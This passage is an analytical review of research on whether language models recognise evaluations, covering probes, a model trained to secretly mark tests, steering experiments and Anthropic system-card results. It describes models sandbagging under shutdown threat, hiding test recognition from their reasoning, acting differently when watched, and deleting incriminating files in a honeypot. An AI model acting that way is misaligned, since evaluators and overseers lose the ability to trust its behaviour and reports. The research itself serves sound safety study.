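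A more generous scale didn't help. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the outputs again from 0 to 100, without telling it to choose the lower rating when in doubt. Ratings above zero were no longer rare, making up 57% to 67% of those for the Olmo models after fine-tuning. But the high ratings mostly went to outputs that reasoned about the assigned role. Among 80 outputs that got 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second, only 4 mentioned anything like an evaluation. The probe predicted the new ratings no better than random directions did, but this is weak evidence about whether it would predict real remarks about testing.

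All the prompts also come from one benchmark, MASK. If a model takes nearly every MASK prompt for a test, differences in probe score may have nothing to do with recognition, and whether the model mentions the test may depend on chance or on the topic. Even a good probe would then show almost no correlation with those mentions. The result therefore counts against using this probe to predict whether a model will mention a test, but it is weak evidence about whether the probe detects recognition that the model doesn't mention.

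### Probe scores and direct answers

Manek compared his probes with the models' own answers. He showed each of his 11 models the items in the SAD oversight set and asked for a one-word answer on whether each prompt was more likely to come from an evaluation or from real deployment. In ten of the models, the accuracy of the answers was lower than the probe's AUROC. He concludes that models often represent the distinction more strongly than they express it.

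AUROC and accuracy aren't on the same scale, though. If the probe's scores have a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, the best accuracy that any threshold can reach is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Best accuracy at that AUROC | Accuracy of direct answers |
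|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 69% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77.0% |

The conversion shrinks the gap but does not remove it in every model. The gap disappears in Gemma 2 9B, and in Gemma 2 2B the answers beat the probe. The gap is largest in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model gave a usable answer on only 60% of the items, so its figure partly reflects trouble following the instruction.

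The probes had two other advantages. Manek picked each probe's best layer on the same items, while the models got only one wording of the question. Also, a model that favours one answer can get half the items wrong even if its probabilities rank them well. A fairer comparison would rank the items by how much more probability the model gives to "evaluation" than to "deployment", and calculate an AUROC from that ranking.

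Word counts alone separate these items almost perfectly, so any remaining gap between the probe's results and the model's answers would be ambiguous. The 3B Qwen model may represent the items as tests without reporting it, or it may just process words like "choice" and "write" differently.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign somewhere in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers call such a model a model organism because they give it a property on purpose to study it. If the training works, the sign (the marker from here on) shows whether the model recognised each prompt as a test, so researchers don't have to ask it.

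The first of two training phases used 164,470 documents, totalling about 90 million tokens, that GPT-4.1 wrote about an invented company called Guild AI. According to the documents, the company's X100 models add the marker exactly once when they judge that they are being evaluated, and never in ordinary use. Training on these documents taught Qwen the rule, and Qwen shows the behaviour more reliably when a system prompt identifies it as an X100 model.

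After this phase, the model used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether it should, which defeated the purpose. Donnelly and colleagues therefore collected its outputs on ten benchmarks and on WildChat, and kept only the benchmark outputs that contained the marker and the WildChat outputs that didn't. They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro edit the reasoning to remove every passage about evaluations or the marker. They trained the model first to imitate 5,000 edited outputs, then to prefer edited outputs to the originals.

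They also made a second copy of each preference pair, in which the rejected answer used the marker incorrectly as well. They deleted the marker from the rejected answer for benchmark prompts and added one for WildChat prompts. This strengthens the behaviour, but it also means that the second phase rewarded the marker on ten benchmarks and penalised it on chat logs. The labels again depended on the source of the prompt, so the model could have learned when to use the marker by learning what benchmark prompts look like.

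The suppression worked fairly well. In a sample across 16 datasets, the original model said in 10.1% of cases that a prompt looked like a test question and in 8.8% that it was being evaluated. After training, these figures fell to 3.4% and 0.3%. Of 714 sampled outputs with the marker, 87% contained no remark about a test question. The model's reasoning and answer combined also became much shorter, often by a factor of two to five, so part of the drop may come from the model writing less.

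### What the marker labels

To validate the marker, Donnelly and colleagues checked whether it changes when the model is told about an evaluation, and whether it appears on the prompts that drew remarks from the original model. The table covers nine of the 16 datasets. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks. EvalAwareBench adds cues that suggest a test to harmful requests, and Triggers does something similar with requests from AgentHarm, whose tasks require using tools over several steps. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in a simulated company where it could, for example, blackmail someone.

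| Dataset | Marker, no statement about evaluation | Marker, told it is being evaluated | Marker, told it is not | Original model: "test question" | Original model: "being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
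| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 27.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| AgentHarm | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

One sentence in the system prompt about whether the model is being evaluated can lower the marker's rate on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1% or raise it on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%, so the marker doesn't depend only on exam layout. But telling the model that an enterprise customer is using it leaves the MMLU rate at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues correctly point out that a deployed model can still be undergoing evaluation. The result also fits a model that has learned a rule about the word "evaluation" and applies it whenever the system prompt says whether it is being evaluated.

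Without such a statement, the marker tends to appear on exam-like questions. When the original model had written that a prompt looked like a test question, the trained model marked it 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% otherwise. The trained model marked only 10.6% of prompts where the original model had written that somebody was evaluating it, which is the kind of awareness that worries safety researchers most, compared with 23.7% of other prompts.

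In the agentic datasets, a missing marker doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test. The original model said that it was being evaluated in 13.5% of Agentic Misalignment cases, but the trained model almost never marks these cases, even when the system prompt states that it is under evaluation. It almost certainly recognised the test when it was told about it, so presumably the marker habit didn't carry over to long scenarios with emails and tools, which look nothing like the training prompts.

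In practice, the marker seems to mean that the model treated a prompt as an exam question, in a format where it learned to use the marker. The marker still labels the model's reaction rather than the prompt's source, since it appears on some WildChat messages and is missing from more than a third of the BBH items. Testing the model on Devbunova's prompts would show how much the marker depends on layout. If the model marked real users' messages when they were given four answer options but did not mark the conversational test items, it would be following layout, as most of Devbunova's probes did.

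The labels may also be noisy. Donnelly and colleagues use one output per prompt, because the share of marked outputs barely changed across eight repetitions. But a stable share doesn't mean that the same prompts get the marker each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the share averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance, the standard deviation would be

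√(0.119 · 0.881 / 200) = 0.023

or 2.3 points, which is not far off. For BBH the same calculation gives 3.4 points, and the observed value was 1.1, so there the prompt largely decides. On EvalAwareBench, much of the label could be luck, which no probe can predict. Using the share of marked outputs for each prompt as its label would reduce this noise.

### Ten probes, a lens and an oracle

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether anything in the activations predicts the marker before the model writes it. They built every method on the original Qwen3.5-27B, so that none of them could learn what the marker means. Four of the ten probes are difference-in-means directions from contrastive prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six were trained on activations from the original model's reasoning on eight benchmarks, taken just before it first mentions a test.

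Donnelly and colleagues also tried two methods that turn activations into words. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, by replacing all later layers with an average linear approximation of their effect. Their score is the probability the lens gives to words such as "benchmark" and "graded", and some versions subtract the probability of words such as "customer" and "app". The second method, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model with extra training to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. They asked the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment.

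The main comparison uses four datasets, each with more than 30 marked and more than 30 unmarked outputs. All methods did best at the last token before the reasoning starts. These are the AUROCs at that token; the last column leaves out BBH.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median | Median without BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 | 0.527 |
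| 16-pair direction | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.477 |
| Best Jacobian Lens version | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 | 0.657 |
| Best Activation Oracle version | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

The 16-pair direction's AUROC of 0.931 on BBH is weak evidence of recognition, because every BBH prompt here starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe reaches 0.979 on BBH at the first token of the user's message, before the model has seen the question. The 16-pair direction probably picks up some trace of the same difference in wording. At the next position, where the reasoning starts, its AUROC on BBH falls to 0.427, which is hard to reconcile with a steady signal of recognition.

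The best probe's median of 0.661 isn't convincing either. Donnelly and colleagues ran 12 neutral directions through the same procedure, and the 95th percentile for those directions at this position was 0.692. Across all ten probes and 11 positions, 8 of the 110 medians exceed the 95th percentile for their position, and chance would produce 5 or 6 if the results were independent. The threshold is somewhat strict because it is a median of percentiles from the separate benchmarks, and a direction would have to score high by chance on several benchmarks at once to get a high median.

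The best probe's most encouraging result is on WildChat, where it predicts fairly well which real users' messages will get the marker (AUROC 0.794, or 0.785 without the X100 system prompt). About 90% of its positive training examples are remarks that a prompt looks like a test question, so it may have learned to detect messages that resemble exam questions, which is also what the marker seems to label. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, where the cues are about the purpose of a request, the probe performs close to chance.

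The Jacobian Lens does somewhat better than the probes, and its lead over the best probe grows from 0.056 to 0.130 when BBH is excluded. However, its score of 0.717 comes from the best of 22 versions, chosen by their scores on the same four datasets. The version closest to Anthropic's published method has a median of 0.531. The best of the Activation Oracle's 18 versions has a median of 0.632, and the untrained copy of the model reaches 0.580 with its own best version, so the special training adds little. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods reliably detects unspoken recognition.

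### Should probes from the original model work on the trained one?

The negative result is informative only if a good probe for the original model should still work after the training. There are reasons to expect this. The training adjusts an existing model instead of building a new one, and MMLU scores fell by only about three points. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction for evaluation barely moved between the later stages of Olmo's training. Adding the 16-pair direction to the trained model's activations also still affects how often the marker appears, so the direction hasn't lost all connection to the behaviour.

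But this training targeted the concept the probes are meant to detect. The model was trained on 90 million tokens about evaluations and how X100 models respond to them, and then trained not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. Training on invented documents also weakened Nutter and colleagues' truth probes, although those documents had no particular connection to the probes.

The six probes built from reasoning are especially at risk of detecting an upcoming remark about a test rather than recognition of the test, because they were trained on activations from just before the model mentions one. The second phase of the model's training penalised those remarks. If it worked by removing the model's disposition to make them, these probes would lose their signal even if the model still recognised every test. The Jacobian Lens has the same weakness, because it measures which words the model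 is disposed to say. It's unclear whether the same failure would occur in a model like Opus 4.6, because a model that has learned on its own not to mention tests may well differ internally from one that was penalised for mentioning them.

Two controls would help to show whether the probes are bad or just transfer badly to the trained model. The first is to score the same ten probes on the original model, using its own remarks on the same four datasets as labels. If the probes predicted the remarks there but not the marker in the trained model, the training would be the likely cause of the failure. Remarks are too rare on some datasets for a small sample to be enough, but at the rates in the table, 2,000 WildChat prompts would give 150 to 200 of each kind.

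The second control is to train a new probe on the trained model, with the marker as the label, and test it on held-out datasets. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this because such a probe might detect the model's plan to write the marker instead of its recognition of a test. The probe would still give a useful upper limit on how well a linear probe could predict the marker. If even this probe failed on EvalAwareBench and Triggers, the marker would be either mostly random on those prompts or determined later, during the model's reasoning. In either case, no probe that reads the prompt could be expected to predict it. If the new probe succeeded, the information would be present in linear form and the ten existing probes would be using the wrong directions.

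## Does changing activations along the direction change what the model does?

Later layers might not use the distinction a probe detects, even if the probe predicts every remark about testing. Researchers check this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, later layers respond to the direction, which classification alone can't show.

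Heidari and colleagues write the intervention as

a′ = a + α · m · v̂

where a is the activation, v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. The factor m is needed because activations in one model or layer can be many times longer than in another. At the steered layer, every prompt's probe score changes by the same amount, α · m, whatever the prompt contains.

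A strength of 0.25 turns an activation of average length that is perpendicular to v̂ by about 14 degrees, and a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees. Anthropic found that 0.25 was roughly the highest strength at which Claude Opus 4.5 still rarely produced garbled or strange outputs. Heidari and colleagues tested strengths up to 1, and some of their models broke down at the larger ones.

A change in the output still doesn't prove that the model was acting on a belief about whether it was being tested. The direction may also represent formality or caution, either of which could change how often the model refuses. Or the direction may control only how readily the model talks about tests. A large enough push in any direction also takes the activations outside their normal range, where the model may lose the ability to refuse or reason carefully.

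Random directions of equal length are a control for that last problem. If steering along them increases harmful behaviour as much as steering along the testing direction does, the increase comes from disturbing the activations rather than from what the testing direction represents. This control can't rule out an effect of style, because a random direction usually doesn't correspond to any particular style. To test for that, a researcher would have to steer along an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus casual users.

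### A model with a known difference between tests and real use

Steering results are easiest to interpret when the researcher already knows how the model behaves differently in tests. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) created such a difference in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model to write Python type hints during tests and leave them out in ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes in a program about what kind of value a variable holds, so they are harmless and easy to count.

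Hua and colleagues computed the steering direction from the 16 pairs about real users and AI evaluators that Heidari and colleagues later reused. They used the model as it was before the type-hint training, so the direction can't contain the rule the model learned afterwards. Steering the trained model towards deployment still weakened the behaviour it had learned for tests and, according to Heidari and colleagues' summary, shifted its outputs towards those of deployment. The learned rule therefore seems to depend on something the original model already represented.

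Steering on prompts from ordinary use can help show what the direction changes. Suppose the model writes type hints in 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary requests, and steering lowers the rate in tests to 20%. If steering only stopped the model from recognizing tests, the rate in ordinary requests would stay at 20%. Both rates would fall if steering made all code more casual. In tests, the odds of a type hint fell from 4 to 0.25, a factor of 16, and the same factor would lower the rate in ordinary requests from 20% to about 1.5%.

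The researchers created the difference in behaviour themselves, and no control can remove this limit of the design. A model trained on an explicit rule about tests can be expected to use whatever it represents about tests, but an ordinary model may represent the distinction just as clearly without using it.

### Steering towards testing makes models talk about tests

Heidari and colleagues steered four ordinary models on 1,000 MASK prompts, one layer at a time, and had GPT-5.4 rate the outputs on the same 0 to 3 scale as before. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and many empty outputs.

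These are the largest increases across several layers and strengths, so they show the direction's best-case effect. For Qwen3-8B, an average of 1.5 could come from half the outputs scoring 3 and the other half scoring 0, so the size of the increase doesn't imply some awareness on every prompt, although Heidari and colleagues say it does.

Steering towards deployment did not consistently lower the ratings, but they were already close to zero without steering (about 0.06 on average for Qwen3-8B). It remains unclear whether the direction can suppress awareness in these models. Testing this would require prompts on which they often mention tests.

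The direction comes from activations recorded right after sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", so adding it may work much like putting such a sentence in the prompt. If so, the model mentions an evaluator more often because the researchers introduced the idea of an evaluator. That would show that the direction has some meaning for the model, but not that the model normally uses it to recognise tests.

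In the Olmo models, too, a direction's accuracy as a probe doesn't predict how strongly it steers the model. The abstract's claim that steering effects grow at every stage of training holds for the 7B model but not for the 32B model. The 32B base version responds most strongly to steering, even though its activations separated tests from real use least well. The effect shrinks after supervised fine-tuning and partly recovers in the final reasoning stage.

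### Compliance with harmful requests

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) ran the first large experiment on behaviour, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They used three 32-billion-parameter models that reason in writing before they answer: QwQ, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (called Distill-Qwen here).

Their probes start from 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair ask for the same thing, such as a post claiming that vaccines contain harmful substances, but one names a plausible website and the other an obviously invented one, with an address at "mockplatform.example". No prompt states that it is a test. A language model then read the reasoning produced in response to each request and copied passages suggesting that the request might be a test, such as "Perhaps the user is testing my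 compliance with such requests." From reasoning with no such passages, it copied passages about the task itself.

Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds. On passages from held-out prompts, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer was 95.4% for QwQ, 95.1% for Qwen3 and 92.7% for Distill-Qwen. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing would get 50%.

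That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because one class consists of passages that talk about testing, so a classifier that looked for the word "testing" might do nearly as well. In QwQ, accuracy fell to about 71% when the probe read the last token before the model began to reason. This result is more informative because the model has not yet written anything about a test. It suggests that the prompt's activations weakly predict whether the model will mention testing, though the probe could be detecting something as simple as the invented web address.

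They then steered by editing the model's weights instead of adding to its activations. In each layer, a feedforward block contains many neurons, and a neuron's input is the dot product of its weights w with the incoming vector x. The edit picks the 800 neurons whose weights point most nearly along the probe direction p and replaces w with w + αp, which changes the input to

(w + αp) · x = w · x + α (p · x)

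The added term is large only when x already points along p, so a positive α amplifies any existing signal and a negative α dampens it. Ordinary steering instead adds the same vector to every activation. The edited neurons' contribution to the residual stream depends on their output weights and need not lie along p.

To measure compliance, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 more pairs of harmful tasks that require a tool, such as forging an academic transcript for Stanford University and forging one for "Test University". They counted a task as carried out if the model filled in the tool call. The table gives percentages, and its figures for remarks about testing come from the held-out requests in the first dataset.

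| Model | Edit | Reasoning shows awareness of a test | Realistic tasks carried out | Hypothetical tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 17.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| QwQ | Less awareness | 0.8 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| QwQ | More awareness | 57.9 | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | None | 22.9 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 | Less awareness | 6.2 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 | More awareness | 44.7 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
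| Distill-Qwen | None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| Distill-Qwen | Less awareness | 0.9 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| Distill-Qwen | More awareness | 27.9 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

In all three models, the edits raised or lowered the rate of remarks about testing as intended. They did the same on HarmBench, where the edit against awareness removed these remarks entirely. So these models had enough awareness to suppress, whereas Heidari and colleagues' models mostly did not.

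Steering affected compliance less consistently. QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out more harmful tasks when their test awareness was raised and fewer when it was lowered. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that these models may try to please the examiner or disregard consequences. A model that takes a forged transcript for an exercise has little reason to refuse it, so this kind of awareness would be closer to recognising a fiction than to recognising an exam.

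In Qwen3, editing activations against or toward test awareness raised compliance. The edit against awareness roughly doubled it on realistic tasks, from 20.1% to 41.8%, and Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that hidden reasoning about tests had been lowering compliance. If so, strengthening that reasoning should have lowered compliance further, but the edit toward awareness raised it by 2.1 and 4.7 points. With 150 prompts, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so those two increases may well be noise. The doubling is too large to be noise, but it could come from damage to the model's ability to refuse. The edit against awareness may also have been much stronger than the edit toward it, since the published limits on α are 0.35 for less awareness and 0.07 for more.

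The main results include no edits along random directions, which would have helped check whether the edits damaged the model. This check matters less for QwQ and Distill-Qwen than for Qwen3. In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, opposite edits had opposite effects on compliance, whereas damage should usually shift compliance the same way for both edits. The direction therefore probably influences compliance in those two models, though it could do so through general carelessness about consequences.

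The results also depend on how compliance is measured. The edits made no significant difference on the first dataset and HarmBench, where a language model judged whether the answer did what the user asked. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge missed partial refusals. But the tool tasks are flawed too, because a model could apparently refuse one by returning an empty call. An edit that impaired the model's ability to do this would look like it had increased compliance.

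Their probe also seems to link testing with make-believe. They trained it only on suspicions of being tested, yet in QwQ the edits lowered recognition of a hypothetical scenario from 32.0% to 7.3% or raised it to 71.2%. This doesn't establish that the two share a direction, because their labels overlap by definition. The judge's instructions define recognising a hypothetical mainly as asking whether the user's intent is "for testing purposes".

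### Deliberately wrong answers

If a model does badly on purpose because it treats a prompt as an evaluation, steering it towards deployment should restore its normal performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The model got 58.6% right with a neutral prompt and 15.6% with a prompt that included a warning about an evaluation, a threat to shut the model down if it seemed dangerous, and an instruction to get as many answers wrong as possible.

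They measured the success of an intervention as the share of the lost accuracy that it restored:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Adding the probe directions restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, so accuracy stayed below 18%. Adding a few sentences to the prompt, which told the model that it was in deployment and needn't worry about a shutdown, restored 83% and raised accuracy to about 51%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder restored at most 25%.

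Those features look like a partial success until one compares them with guessing. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that answered at random would get 25% right, well above the 15.6% of a model that avoids the right answer on purpose. On the recovery scale, random answers score

(25 − 15.6) / 43 = 21.9%

One of the five unrelated features, for Japanese emoticons, restored 21.8% at one strength and 20.7% at another. A model would score almost exactly that if changing its activations had made it lose track of which answer to avoid. The best feature of all restored 25%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 26.4%, one or two points above guessing. Nguyen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the features changed what the model believed or just added noise, but the comparison with guessing favours noise.

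The failure of the probe directions is harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use its representation of testing when it deliberately does badly. That fits the prompt, which directly orders wrong answers, so the model can comply without representing whether the evaluation is real. The sentences that restored 83% also removed the threat as well as changing the setting. Another possibility is that the steering was too weak. Nguyen and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 on normalised directions, and if those numbers are plain lengths rather than multiples of the activation's length, the steering may have had little effect on the model. Comparing how far the steering moved the probe's own score with the usual gap between test and deployment prompts would show whether it was too weak.

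### Why the best probe may be a poor lever

The tilt that Marks and Tegmark warned about can also make an accurate probe's direction steer the model badly. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Test prompts average 1 on the first and deployment prompts average 0, while both average 0 on the second. Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because formality affects both.

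The difference in means is (1,0), and as a probe it has an AUROC of about 0.76 if the activations are normally distributed. The best linear probe is proportional to (1,−0.9). Its AUROC is about 0.95, because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels the variation that the two coordinates share. But steering along (1,−0.9) would also lower the second coordinate, on which the classes don't differ, so much of the change would be unrelated to testing.

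Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher sets. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the classes, as in the example. A very large λ leaves just the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering consistently favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

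Neither concept is testing or fiction, so the result applies to the experiments above only by analogy. It suggests that the type of probe didn't limit Nguyen and colleagues' steering, because they already steered along the difference in means. The result may matter more for Abdelnabi and Salem, who used a trained classifier. However, Sadeghi and Becker caution that their results concern their own family of directions, not trained probes in general.

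Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is also fairer than the usual one between directions of equal length. Changes of the same length can disrupt the model a lot along one direction and very little along another, so a random control of equal length may disrupt it too little. They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, measured as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. This can't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, but it would make a better baseline for steering towards deployment.

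### Suppressing "fake" and "fictional" inside Claude

The most informative experiments on testing and fiction together are in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. They used a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to look for features whose activity had grown most on tests of misaligned behaviour.

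Several of these features concerned fakeness. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", activates on false statements and made-up terms. It ranked first on a set of honeypots, staged situations that give a model the chance to misbehave for its own benefit. For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so they can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about a test. Another feature, for fictional content and entities, was among the ten that grew most on tests of blackmail.

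The researchers then suppressed 14 directions in the same model, one at a time, by steering against them at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of short prompts. These four included a fiction direction, from "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", and a testing direction, from a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI in conversation.

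Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test in over 80% of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often it mentioned the test. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of the honeypots and in 8% to 9% at most. In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that had been leaking its techniques to students, and it deleted the incriminating files when the testing direction was suppressed. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test. This is suggestive evidence that recognizing a test can affect the model's behavior even when it doesn't mention the test.

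As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features of the same length as the other features. Remarks about testing fell less, and the model took no misaligned actions in 1,000 trials (100 honeypots for each random feature), so the 8% to 9% is unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general. However, Anthropic didn't standardize the length of the directions from pairs of prompts. The random features therefore match the other ten features in length but not the fiction and testing directions, which may have pushed the model harder.

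There is also reason to doubt that the "fake or suspicious content" feature affects behaviour by changing whether the model thinks it is being tested. According to the system card, the words the feature makes more likely include "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake". Many honeypots involve fraud and cover-ups, so a model with this feature suppressed might be slower to notice that deleting audit evidence is wrong, whether or not it thinks the evidence is real. Anthropic considers it less likely that its directions mix awareness with ethics, because neither the pairs nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour. This is a fair defence of the pairs, but a feature that promotes "fraud" comes rather close to referring to bad behaviour.

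In a second experiment, another model acted as an auditor and led Sonnet 4.5 through 50 longer scenarios. Suppressing the direction from the fictional and real sentences, or the "fake or suspicious content" feature, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the largest effects were well above those of suppressing random features. Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and it did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

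This is the best evidence so far that a direction for fiction can affect how a model behaves in a test. It doesn't show that fiction and testing share a direction. A staged scenario is both invented and a test, so suppressing either idea could make the model take the scenario more seriously. The researchers found six of the features by informal methods, such as looking for features that point the same way as the pairs. Those six include features for fantasy, for living in a simulation or dream, and for tests from fate or God. That hints at some overlap between fiction and testing, but the system card doesn't say which method found each feature.

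Suppression didn't increase misaligned actions on every test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned the test every time, and suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, where the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, misaligned actions stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering, so the newer model's better behaviour can't all be due to recognising tests.

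Anthropic also checked whether the same features predict behaviour when their activations aren't changed. It sampled 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often to leave enough answers that didn't. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training separated aligned from misaligned answers weakly but better than chance. The separation was weaker still when the researchers used only the activations from the prompt. Evidently, a large change to a feature's activation can change behaviour even if the feature explains very little of the behaviour's natural variation.

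For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training data that resembled honeypots and repeated the steering with somewhat different directions. One was an average over Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts, and another again contrasted fiction with reality. Suppressing these directions usually reduced remarks about testing in the automated audits and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Steering with random features had similar but smaller effects, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

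The results on other tests were weaker. Suppressing some of the directions slightly increased misaligned actions on the blackmail test, while suppressing random features did not. Two related tests showed no change. On tests of whether the model deceives or flatters users, suppressing several directions made it behave worse, suppressing others made it behave better, and random features sometimes had effects of similar size. Suppression had no significant effect on questions about practical biology, so there was no sign that the model was holding back knowledge because it suspected a test.

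During training, a feature for narrative prose in Opus 4.5 had the second-largest increase of any feature on the blackmail test. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly regard such scenarios as low-stakes fiction or role-play, but says the significance of this is unclear. Steering against this feature on the blackmail test, and separately on requests for bedtime stories, would show whether it affects the model's choices or only its prose.

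In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that it mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic still describes the effects on behaviour as modest. Earlier results from Opus 4.5 showed that this combination is possible, because steering changed what that model said about tests more reliably than how it behaved during them.
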